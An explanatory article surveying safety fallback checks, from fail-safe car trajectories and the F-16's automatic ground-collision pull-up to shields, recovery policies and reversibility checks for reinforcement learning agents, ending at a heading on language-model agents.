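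### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

Christian Pek and colleagues describe a safety layer for cars in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020). An ordinary planner supplies the route. For each nearby road user, the safety layer calculates every position that person or vehicle could legally reach over the next few seconds, then checks that the first stretch of the route avoids all those positions. It also computes a fail-safe trajectory from the end of that stretch to a state where the car can stay safe, such as a standstill clear of the junction. If the next check fails, the car follows the trajectory it already has, as with gatekeeper.

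Within several seconds, the possible positions may spread across most of a junction. A planner that had to avoid all of them for the entire turn might never set off. The layer needs only a short piece of the turn and a way to stop after it. As the car moves forward, new observations rule out many of the positions.

Pek and colleagues tested the layer on critical situations they had recorded in real city traffic, such as a left turn at a junction and a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car carried out only safe trajectories, even when the researchers gave it a planner that ignored other road users. This is strong evidence that safety didn't depend on the planner. It is weaker evidence of how the car would affect traffic, because people in a recording can't react to it, and a handful of situations is too few to estimate an accident rate.

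### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Fighter pilots have relied on a fallback check for more than a decade. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to fly into the ground. The pilot in these cases is usually disoriented, distracted, or unconscious from a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of deaths in F-16s, and the system could prevent 98% of them.

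The fallback is a single fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls upright and then pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. While the pilot flies, the computer repeatedly predicts the path this manoeuvre would take from the aircraft's current state and compares it with a stored terrain map. It takes over when the predicted path, with a margin for error, is about to touch the ground. This check doesn't depend on where the pilot is going or whether the pilot is awake.

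For example, an F-16 diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second (about 490 knots) with its wings level can pull out at 5 g in about five seconds, losing about 450 metres of height. The computer therefore has to predict about five seconds ahead, similar to the car making an emergency stop, on a mission that may last hours. If the aircraft is upside down, it must first roll upright, and it loses nearly 180 metres more for each second that takes.

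A gentler manoeuvre would make the system interrupt too much deliberate low flying, because at 2 g the same recovery would take more than 1,600 metres of height. Air Combat Command, which supplies the US Air Force's fighter units, requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Pilots would have good reason to switch off a system that interfered more often.

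Popular Science describes two flights over a Nevada training range in which the pilots lost consciousness. The system took over at about 2,600 feet (800 metres) above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet (1,200 metres) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that a student pilot from an allied country survived the same way and later met the squadron that had tested the system.

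The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by F-16 manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three saves of F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it in two of its jets, according to Aviation Week.

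These are the most convincing results for any fallback check described here, because people would very probably have died without it. But the conditions are unusually favourable. The ground doesn't move, maps show where it is, and the sky above is nearly always empty, so one manoeuvre works almost everywhere. Avoiding other aircraft, which do move, takes a separate system that the Air Force is working to combine with this one.

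The pull-up also doesn't make the aircraft safe indefinitely, because it is still burning fuel and somebody has to land it. Auto GCAS gives an unconscious pilot time to wake up, which was all the pilots in the Nevada cases needed.

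## Shielding in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its task policy to collect more reward over time. It therefore learns which actions are bad partly by taking them.

A reinforcement learning agent can crash a thousand times in a video game without harm while it learns to avoid walls, but a real car can't. Researchers therefore put safety filters, called shields, around learning agents. A shield can work both during and after training. Subtracting reward for unsafe actions is simpler, but according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in Communications of the ACM, it doesn't guarantee that the agent will never choose an unsafe action, even after training.

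Some shields give the agent a list of allowed actions and let it choose. Others let the agent choose an action first and then replace any unsafe one. Replacement works with almost any learning program, but the program must credit the reward to the action that was carried out. Otherwise, an agent that tries to drive into a wall while its shield brakes would learn that driving into walls is fairly harmless.

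### Shields computed in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. In their approach, engineers supply a safety rule and a simplified model of the world with a finite number of states. The computer treats the model as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst outcome the model allows. A state is winning if the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield blocks every action that could lead out of the winning states.

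Suppose a drone flies along a street divided into cells. Cells 1 to 5 are open, and a building starts at cell 6. At each step the drone can hover or fly one cell west or east. The wind may then push it east by up to one cell if it started the step in cells 1 to 3, or up to two if it started in cells 4 or 5, where tall buildings funnel the air.

The computer first marks the building as lost. In cell 5, a two-cell gust would carry the drone into the building even if it flew west, so the computer marks cell 5 too. In cell 4, a drone flying west can't immediately hit the building, but the same gust would leave it in cell 5, so the computer marks cell 4 on the next sweep. In cell 3, flying west leaves the drone in cell 2 or 3, whatever the wind does. Neither cell is marked, so the process stops.

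| Cell | Can the wind force a crash? | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | west, hover, east |
| 2 | no | west, hover |
| 3 | no | west |
| 4 | yes, in two steps | none |
| 5 | yes, in one step | none |

The shield stops the drone from flying east out of cell 2, even though the building is four cells away and the drone would reach cell 4 at most on that step. A check that covered only the next step would have allowed the move.

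This is the elimination that finds the viability kernel, with the wind as the disturbance, so nobody has to name a fallback.

The computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, but models are large. The review reports that the best methods handle billions of states and that real applications may need far more. If each variable takes 100 values, a billion states corresponds to between four and five variables, which is no more than Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can handle.

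Engineers can shrink the model by leaving out everything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. According to the review, this can make the shield computable even when the best task policy isn't. This supports the claim that safety needs less foresight than the task, but only for jobs where the two depend on different things.

A shield can also make learning easier. In one of the review's demonstrations, a drone had to deliver a package on a small grid while a second drone tried to hit it. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned the job much faster than an unshielded agent because it only had to learn the route. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

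### Allowing a small risk

Treating the wind as an opponent can be too cautious. Suppose that in cells 4 and 5 the two-cell gust comes only 5% of the time and the air is otherwise still. Let $p_4$ and $p_5$ be the chances of a crash from those cells if the drone flies west from then on. Then

$$p_5 = 0.05 + 0.95\,p_4, \qquad p_4 = 0.05\,p_5$$

which gives a risk of about 5.2% in cell 5 and 0.26% in cell 4. A probabilistic shield blocks an action if the risk after it exceeds a chosen limit. With a limit of 1%, the drone may visit cell 4 but not cell 5.

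The limit applies to each step separately, so the risks add up. A drone that visits cell 4 and flies back out 1,000 times has about a 93% chance of crashing, even though the shield approved every visit. The review discusses this weakness and accepts it. Methods that track past risks tend to be hard to compute, and they block actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm. Over unlimited time, almost any repeated risk will eventually cause a failure, so designers usually limit the horizon to a period such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

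In a second demonstration, wind displaced a drone 5% of the time, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. With a risk limit of zero, the drone flew around a building and received less reward. With limits of 3% and 5%, it flew between the buildings but kept a little further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The drones with these two limits learned faster and received more reward than the unshielded drone or the one that could take no risk.

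### Model predictive shielding

A shield computed in advance covers every state, including the many that the agent never visits. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed checking only the state the agent is about to enter. At each step, the program does the following:

1. It predicts the next state if the agent takes the task policy's action.
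2. From there, it simulates the fallback policy for up to $N$ steps.
3. If the simulated path reaches the safe set without passing through an unacceptable state, the agent takes the task policy's action.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the fallback's action. This includes the case in which the $N$ steps run out.

In symbols, let $x_0=x$ and $x_{i+1}=f(x_i,k_b(x_i))$ be the path that the fallback $k_b$ would follow from state $x$. With $S$ as the acceptable states and $S_b$ as the safe set, the states that pass the test are

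$$R_N=\{\,x : \text{for some } t<N,\; x_t\in S_b \text{ and } x_0,\dots,x_t\in S\,\}$$

The proof of safety is the same induction as for Black-Box Simplex. The agent starts in the safe set, which is part of $R_N$, and every step keeps it in $R_N$. The test approves an action only if it leads to a state in $R_N$, and after a rejection the agent follows the fallback, whose remaining path still leads to the safe set. The method can recompute that path at any time because the model is exact and deterministic, so it doesn't store the path as Black-Box Simplex does.

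Each check takes at most $N$ steps of simulation, which is far faster than proving in advance that a learned policy is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani, Li and Xu (2021) timed such a proof for a cart that balances a pole. Proving safety for 25 steps took about 24 minutes, and the time grew roughly a hundredfold for every ten steps added. They estimate that 200 steps would take more than $10^{30}$ years.

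Once an agent is trained, however, a fallback check can easily take most of the computing time. In the same paper, choosing an action took 36 milliseconds with a 100-step shield and 0.2 milliseconds without one. The task policy was a small neural network, and all the computation for looking ahead had been done during training.

### A fallback in two stages

Bastani's fallback has two parts. The first holds the machine steady near a point of rest, such as a cart standing still with its pole upright, and engineers prove in advance that this works within a small region. The second is a recovery policy that brings the machine from its current state into that region. Reinforcement learning can train the recovery policy, which needs no proof because, as in Black-Box Simplex, each check tests what the policy would do.

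In a simulation, the cart had to roll to the right without letting the pole lean more than about 9 degrees. The task policy had trained on runs of 200 steps, and it never broke the limit in runs of that length, even without a shield. Adding the shield kept the cart equally safe but reduced how far it traveled. In runs of 1,000 steps, the policy almost always broke the limit without the shield and never did with it.

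When Bastani also tried the shield without the recovery policy, the cart had to stay so close to rest that it could hardly move. A safe set on its own therefore gives an agent very little freedom. Most of the freedom comes from the states around the safe set, and the recovery policy determines how far those states extend.

### What remains when the dynamics are random

If wind or sensor noise disturbs the machine, one simulated run proves little because the next may end differently. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani (2019) simulate the fallback many times with random disturbances. At each time step they draw a box around all the simulated positions, forming a tube. They allow the action only if the whole tube avoids unacceptable states and ends inside the safe set.

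Computing the tube takes many samples. To make the method fast enough to test, Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They acknowledge that this breaks the guarantee, but the agent was safe in every test. In the hardest task, steering a car-like particle around obstacles, the agent's chance of reaching the goal dropped by about 20%.

The statistical version drops the tube. It simulates the task policy's action followed by the fallback $K$ times, and allows the action only if all $K$ runs succeed. If the true chance of failure were $\varepsilon$ or more, the chance that every run succeeded would be at most $(1-\varepsilon)^K$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the program needs

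$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}\right\rceil$$

runs. Bastani and colleagues compared the time that each version took to choose one action for the cart.

| $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Runs in the statistical version | Time, statistical version | Time, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 5% | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
| 1% | 459 | 3.0 s | 1,958 s |

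Three seconds is a big improvement on half an hour, but still too slow for a car that needs a command every tenth of a second.

The guarantee is also limited to one step. If every step may carry a 1% risk, it provides almost no assurance that a run of 200 steps will be safe. Li and Bastani point out that, under their assumptions, no method could guarantee safety forever, because a large enough disturbance may come at any step.

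Bastani and colleagues do prove a guarantee for an unlimited run, by making the test stricter as time passes. They assume that disturbances are bounded, and they divide the total allowance $\varepsilon$ among the steps so that step $t$, counting from zero, gets

$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2(t+1)^2}$$

These shares add up to $\varepsilon$, and $\delta$ is divided in the same way. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both 5%, the first check needs 114 runs. By the 200th step, a check needs about 18.5 million runs, which would take 34 hours at the speed in the table. Bastani and colleagues expect people to use a constant allowance in practice and settle for the guarantee on each step.

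Randomness therefore makes fallback checks less attractive. A short check could protect a drive of any length only because each approved plan was certain to work. If each approval has a small chance of being wrong, the risk of a mistake grows over the drive. Checking the worst case avoids this but requires wider safety margins.

### Agents that stall

Bastani and colleagues also simulated a bicycle that had to get past two obstacles. The task policy on its own had an accident in every run. With the shield there were no accidents, but in about half the runs the bicycle stopped and made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in the way. When they made the obstacles four times as wide, the bicycle spent almost all its time standing still.

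In such a position, the task policy keeps proposing to ride forward and the check keeps rejecting it. Riding around the obstacle would be safe, but the task policy doesn't propose it and the fallback isn't designed to search for that route.

Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure this loss as *recovery regret*:

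$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{1}_b(x)\,\big(V^*(x)-Q^*(x,k_b(x))\big)\Big]$$

Here $V^*(x)$ is the most reward the agent could still collect from state $x$, and $Q^*(x,k_b(x))$ is the most it could collect if it first took the fallback's action. The factor $\mathbb{1}_b(x)$ is one where the shield intervenes and zero elsewhere. The average is over the states the agent visits. Regret is therefore high if the shield intervenes often, or if its interventions greatly reduce the reward the agent can still collect.

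### Planning a better recovery

Dynamic model predictive shielding leaves the safety test as it was and changes what happens after a rejection. Instead of switching straight to the fallback, the program searches for a short sequence of actions $u_0,\dots,u_n$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\gamma^i\, r(x_i,u_i)+\gamma^n\, Q(x_n,u_n)$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below one. $Q$ is the learning program's own estimate of the reward that would follow. The search considers only states from which the original fallback would still work. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and if the search finds nothing, the old fallback takes over. The learning program also learns from the planner's actions, so in time it proposes fewer actions that the shield rejects.

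Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 13 simulated tasks. In five, only the agent moved. In the other eight, a robot had to get past moving obstacles or through gaps in rotating walls around its goal. One kind of robot could accelerate in any direction, and the other had two driven wheels. The table compares ordinary shielding with the dynamic version, which planned five steps ahead. Each episode lasted up to 500 steps.

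| Task | Robot | Interventions per episode, ordinary | Interventions per episode, dynamic | Reward, ordinary | Reward, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles | free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One rotating wall | free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two rotating walls | free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Two thick rotating walls | free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles | wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
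| One rotating wall | wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Two rotating walls | wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Two thick rotating walls | wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Across the eight tasks, the average number of interventions per episode fell from 90 to 21, and the average reward rose from 7.3 to 11.9. Most of the gain in reward came from two tasks where ordinary shielding had failed almost completely. At the thick walls, the ordinary fallback pushed the free-moving robot back out each time it tried to enter a gap, and most runs never got past the first wall. Training could make this worse, because a better-trained policy headed more directly for the goal and the shield stopped it more often.

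The experiments also included three learning methods that discourage unsafe behavior without a shield: constrained policy optimization (CPO), PPO-Lagrangian and TD3. None earned a positive average reward on any of the eight moving tasks. The penalties led them to avoid the obstacles and therefore the goal, yet most still occasionally broke the safety rules. On the five static tasks, they often did as well as the shielded agents or better. Another method, REVEL, which also guarantees safety, ran only on the static tasks and usually did worse than either kind of shielding.

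### Does the planning come back?

Dynamic shielding puts a planner inside the shield, even though the fallback check was supposed to spare the system from planning. The planner takes a lot of computation. Each search explored about 1,000 states and took 0.4 seconds in unoptimised code, and each state had to pass its own fallback check. In a separate test with horizons from two to nine steps, the searching needed grew roughly exponentially with the horizon.

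To find out how much planning was necessary, Banerjee and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 5 and 9 steps on the task with two thick walls and the free-moving robot. With a horizon of 1, the robot earned much less reward and set off the shield much more often. It learned faster with a horizon of 9 than with 5, but its final performance was the same.

Five steps were probably enough because the estimate $Q$ accounted for everything after them. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited searching, recovery regret is at most proportional to $\gamma^n$. But with a common discount of $\gamma = 0.99$, five steps lower that limit by only about 5%, so the theorem explains little of the improvement. More of it must come from $Q$ becoming more accurate during training. The agent still needed long-range foresight, which it learned over 200,000 steps of practice.

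The planner only makes the agent more useful. Even a very poor planner would leave the agent just as safe, because every planned state has to pass the old check and the old fallback remains available. The planner also runs only after a rejection. Staying safe still takes one simulation of one fallback, while making progress near danger takes a search. This assumes an exact model with no randomness, so the program knows where every wall and obstacle will be.

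### When the fallback hardly works

Planning can't help much if the fallback works from too few states. Goodall tested a shield with a linear fallback, which corrects the machine in proportion to how far it is from a point of rest. One task was to make Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with 11 state variables, hop forward without falling. The robot earned one point for each step on which it stayed up, plus a bonus for moving forward.

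The shield intervened on every one of the 1,000 steps. The robot never fell and scored exactly 1,000 points, the full reward for staying up. Ordinary and dynamic model predictive shielding also scored 1,000, the dynamic version presumably because its planner may only use states from which the fallback works, and hopping soon takes the robot out of those states. Goodall concludes that complex robots may need richer or learned fallbacks. CPO, which has no shield, earned only 1,005 points and was not always safe, so the shields reduced reward very little by comparison.

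Shielding reduced the reward more when the cart with the pole had to keep moving at a set speed. Goodall's shield scored 31 points, ordinary shielding 43 and dynamic shielding 65, all with perfect safety at the end of training. CPO scored 152, more than double the best shield's reward, with a safety probability of 98%. Whether the extra reward justifies the 2% risk depends on how serious it is if the pole falls.

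Goodall's method also reduces the number of simulations. For $\varepsilon=0.01\%$ and $\delta=1\%$, the statistical version would need about 46,000 runs per check. Goodall's method calculates, for each step, a single region that should contain nearly all possible outcomes, so a stricter limit takes no extra computing time. With a 100-step fallback, choosing an action for the cart took about 6.5 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for 5,000 sampled runs. The calculation depends on an accurate learned model of the cart, and the agent broke the safety rules early in training, before the model was good enough.

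### When the agent can't see everything

All of these shields need to know the current state. Suppose the drone in the street has a poor position sensor and could be in cell 2 or cell 3. Hovering is safe in cell 2 but not in cell 3, so the shield can allow only flying west. If the drone could be in cell 3 or cell 4, no action is certain to be safe, so the shield has to prevent that uncertainty from arising.

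The game then has to cover sets of cells instead of single cells. Five open cells form 31 possible sets, and 30 cells form more than a billion. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, computing policies for such problems is hard or even impossible in general. A shield can avoid some of this difficulty by allowing only some of the safe actions. The review reports that researchers have built such shields for non-trivial examples, and that these guarantee safety and may also speed up learning.

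Bastani and colleagues used a simpler rule for a bicycle in a hallway, where the bicycle could see only what its laser scanner reached. The check required the bicycle to be able to stop within the area it could see, which is the Highway Code's rule for drivers. As in the other tests, the shielded bicycle was safe, even when they raised its top speed.

The rule treats everything out of sight as a possible wall, which is enough in a hallway where nothing else moves. If a second bicycle could come round the corner, the check would also have to assume a top speed for hidden traffic, as it does for a car at a blind corner.

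## Fallbacks when the safe states or the dynamics are unknown

A car's computer doesn't know the full current state at a blind corner, but engineers have given it a model of the brakes and a definition of a crash. A rover on a poorly surveyed planet may have much less information. If nobody knows in advance which slopes it can climb, its computer can't simulate the drive back, so the rover has to learn what is safe, or how to get back, while it works.

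### Reversible and safe

One common approach is to check whether an action can be undone. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control*, say that two states are reversible if some sequence of actions leads from the first to the second and another leads back. Checking reversibility is attractive because it doesn't require a list of dangers. A robot that can still get back to its starting state hasn't fallen off a cliff or broken a leg, even if nobody listed those as dangers.

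But whether a step can be reversed doesn't determine whether it is harmful. A drone that flies up to a bedroom window, hovers there and flies home has reversed all its movements, but it has still invaded somebody's privacy. A drone that drops a parcel on the right doorstep may have no way to pick it up again, but this is harmless because the customer wants the parcel left there.

If the state includes everything, hardly anything is reversible, because batteries drain and people remember what they saw. In practice, engineers compare a short list of variables, such as position and speed, so a reversibility check detects only harms that affect those variables.

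### Exploring without getting stranded

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safe exploration as keeping the ability to return. They compare it to skiers who stay out of a valley that has no lift back up. Suppose an agent sets out from home and somebody recalls it at a random time $T$, when it is in state $x_T$. Its way of exploring is safe at level $\delta$ if, for some return policy $\pi_r$,

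$$\Pr\big(\text{the agent gets home from } x_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big)\ \ge\ \delta$$

The probability covers both chance events and uncertainty about the terrain. The agent has to use the same return policy for every terrain it considers possible. If only one of two paths leads back and the agent can't find out which, the agent isn't safe, even though a way back certainly exists.

Finding the best way to explore under this constraint is NP-hard. A fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and nobody has found one. The proof shows that even checking one simple outing can be this hard.

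For example, suppose the way home passes through a row of gates with three doors each, and hidden switches determine which doors are open. One switch may control doors at several gates, opening some when it is on and others when it is off. An agent with no information about the switches has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one setting of the switches leaves an open door at every gate. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. Finding the way home would be easy with a known map. It is hard here because parts of the map are unknown and depend on one another.

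Moldovan and Abbeel's approximation replaces all the possible terrains with one average terrain. On its own, this could make a dangerous move look safe. If a slope has a 50% chance of being climbable, the rover has a 50% chance of climbing it on each try in the average terrain, so it seems certain to get up eventually. A real slope is either climbable or not, and trying again doesn't help. They therefore subtract a penalty for each uncertain move and prove that the result never overstates the chance of getting home.

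The computer first finds the return policy with the best corrected chance from each place, then the best way to explore that keeps this chance, averaged over possible recall times, at $\delta$ or more. Efficient methods exist for both steps. The penalty makes the method cautious. In one small example, it estimated a 20% risk of being stranded as 40%.

The method was tested on a simulated rover exploring a real map of Mars, 2 kilometres by 1 kilometre, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could drive down slopes of 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out.

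| Required chance of return | Information gained about the terrain | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 s |

Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned the least. Requiring certainty that the rover could return made exploration impossible. Planning with the constraint took about three to seven times as long as planning without it, because the computer had to plan both the outing and a way home over uncertain ground.

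### Learning the way back

Moldovan and Abbeel's method needs a probability for every possible terrain. Reinforcement learning can do without these probabilities if the agent practises getting back.

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies. The task policy attempts the job, then the reset policy tries to return the machine to its starting state for the next attempt. The program also learns to estimate how well a reset would go after each possible action. If a successful reset scores one and a failed one scores zero, this estimate is the probability of getting back. The reset policy takes over whenever the estimate for a proposed action falls below a threshold. If resets keep failing, a person has to put the machine back by hand.

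This check only runs some small neural networks, normally 20, and uses the lowest of their estimates, whereas model predictive shielding simulates the fallback. The check takes very little computation because the program has already learned from practice what usually follows, but the estimates may be wrong in unfamiliar states.

In simulations by Eysenbach and colleagues, a robot arm learning to push a puck eventually earned the same reward as with ordinary training, with half as many manual resets. A two-legged robot learning to run near a cliff earned more reward than with ordinary training and needed about a tenth as many manual resets. With one network instead of 20, the arm failed to learn its task.

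A fallback often doesn't need to return the robot all the way to the start. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a recovery policy that only has to reach a nearby state where trouble is unlikely. The method also learns to estimate risk, roughly the probability of breaking a safety rule later. The recovery policy takes over when the estimated risk of a proposed action exceeds a limit. Before the robot starts its task, the method trains the policy and the risk estimate on recordings of failures, such as a robot steering into the nearest obstacle.

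The researchers divided the number of successes by the number of violations. In six simulated tasks, this ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's. It was three times higher on a real surgical research robot, which had to move its instrument to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Without the recordings, results were much worse. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened, so the risk estimate had detected the danger but the recovery failed.

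Many shields credit the reward to the action the agent carried out, but Recovery RL credits it to the action the task policy proposed. The task policy thus learns that the recovery policy will send it back if it proposes a risky action. Without this change, the task policy rarely succeeded. What it learns is valid only while the recovery policy stays on.

A fixed risk limit works badly where the fallback is risky too. Suppose the limit is 5%, the proposed action has a 31% risk and the fallback has a 30% risk. Switching to the fallback interrupts the task for almost no benefit. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare the two risks instead. Their method, SAILR, intervenes if

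$$\bar Q(x,u)-\bar Q(x,k_b(x))>\eta$$

Here $\bar Q(x,u)$ is the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action $u$ in state $x$ and then follows the fallback $k_b$. Engineers supply the fallback, such as slowing to a stop, and the program learns the risk estimate or calculates it from a model. During training, each intervention counts as the end of the attempt and brings a penalty, so the task policy learns to stay safe without the shield.

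Wagener and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be nearly as safe as the fallback. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe and that the fallback is very likely to be safe from the starting state, though not necessarily from every state. The threshold $\eta$ has to be small because the extra risk can build up. With a discount of 0.99, allowing 0.1% more risk at each step can add up to 10%.

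SAILR was tested on two simulated robots, with safety violations counted both during training and afterwards without the shield. On a running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a height range, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than rival methods. A simple check that predicted the height after the proposed action prevented every violation during training, but the trained policy was consistently unsafe once the check was removed. Checks that predicted several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without them.

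### Reversibility in place of safety rules

These learned fallbacks all need somebody to define a failure or a successful reset. Pflueger and Everett try to avoid this requirement with RL-SAVMPC, which needs only a simulator and a safe starting state. The program simulates the proposed action and searches for a way back to the previous state, or very close to it. If it finds one, the agent takes the action. If not, the task policy proposes another action, and after enough failures the program stops the training run and starts a new one.

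The method assumes that the agent cannot leave an unsafe state. If the agent can get back from a new state to a safe one, the new state must be safe. The agent starts somewhere safe, so by induction it stays safe. Accepting a return to somewhere "very close" leaves a small chance of a violation near the boundary.

Pflueger and Everett tested the method on a cart that balanced a pole and received more reward for letting the pole lean, and on a robot that had to get past a sinkhole.

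| Method | Pole: runs with a violation | Pole: reward | Sinkhole: runs with a violation | Sinkhole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 77.3% | 542 | 4.6% | 959 |
| Leave No Trace | 58.5% | 120 | 6.1% | 376 |
| Shield with the exact safety rules | 0% | 538 | 0% | 782 |
| RL-SAVMPC | 0% | 534 | 0% | 843 |

RL-SAVMPC did about as well as a shield with the exact rules. Leave No Trace had to learn from experience whether it could get back, while RL-SAVMPC could test this in the simulator from the first step.

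The search is fairly short in these tasks because the agent only has to undo one step. It would be much longer for a car on a motorway. To undo a tenth of a second of driving at 70 mph, the car has to return to the same spot at the same speed, so it would have to leave at the next exit and come round again. That could take many minutes, far longer than an emergency stop.

Pflueger and Everett justify their assumption by treating any violation as catastrophic, leaving the robot beyond repair and beyond anyone's control. This is true of a robot that has fallen off a cliff, but not of a car that drives into a street closed for a children's party, because the car can turn round and drive out again. At each step on the way in, the program would find a way back and approve the action.

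Adding a permanent mark to the state would fix this. If entering the closed street sets a mark that nothing can clear, the car can never return to its previous state, so the program rejects the action. But somebody has to specify when to set the mark, and that requires the safety rule that the method was supposed to do without.

### Finding the point of no return

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. If nobody can reset the machine, the agent can't use what it learned.

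*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to a choice between two actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which is which without trying one, and after that it can't switch.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a broader result about agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in any world a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never rule out that something it has stopped trying is now the best option, so it has to keep trying everything. Eventually it either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, and for a capable agent in the real world, losing that ability would mean losing many others. The proof assumes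 that the agent can't get nearly perfect reward forever, because if it could, it could stop exploring.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measured how learning agents cope when mistakes become harder to undo. In one simulation, a robot arm moved objects around a table with no resets. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. With a shelf to catch the objects, the arm pushed them off just as often but could always get them back.

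Shaik and Venkataraman also tested Leave No Trace, Recovery RL and several other methods on a robot that had to get past a trap. The robot got stuck more often when the trap was larger. When they weakened the trap's pull enough for the robot to escape, methods with learned resets never got stuck. Another method, MoReFree, learned to cross the strong trap at high speed, but it got caught while exploring. The researchers also built a shield that accurately predicted whether a state was recoverable, but it prevented failures mainly where the robot could still avoid the trap.

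An agent needs another source of information to learn the limit without crossing it. In a simulator, it can fall off a cliff and start again. *Learning to Undo*, a method from 2025, let agents in two test environments restore an earlier state after a mistake. These agents had over 99% fewer catastrophic failures and illegal actions than ordinary learning agents. Training in a simulator helps a real robot only if the simulator correctly represents what can't be undone. If a simulated robot can easily gather up spilled sand, the robot won't learn to avoid spilling it.

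In demonstrations such as those recorded for Recovery RL, people deliberately cross the limit under supervision. In one task, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results. This approach assumes that the failures are acceptable and that the recordings cover the kinds of failure the robot will meet. The first assumption is reasonable for knocking over blocks but not for crashing aircraft.

A known safe starting region lets the agent begin without failures, though it gives the agent no information about what lies beyond it. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, point out that without some prior knowledge, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe. They give the agent a set of safe actions that let it move freely, and they count a further action as safe only if the agent can certainly return to that set without danger.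 Goodall also assumes a known region where the fallback keeps the system safe. The region can be small if a learned policy steers the system back to it, as in Bastani's two-stage fallback and in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Roderick and colleagues use analogies to learn about places the agent hasn't visited. Their example is Philippe Petit, who in 1974 walked a tightrope between two towers a thousand feet high. A walker can practise on a similar rope a few feet off the ground, where a fall does little harm. The agent is given a function that matches risky actions with similar safe ones and sets an upper limit on how much their results can differ. If that limit is too low, for example because it doesn't allow for stronger wind between the towers, practising on the low rope could make the high one look safer than it is.

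Plaut and colleagues also let an agent ask a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and assume that what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones. They prove that, over time, the agent asks less often and performs nearly as well as the mentor on average. The mentor must already be able to recognise the danger, and the guarantee improves very slowly when a state has many variables. With ten variables, halving the bound on the average loss takes about four million times as many steps.

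## What a language-model agent could fall back to

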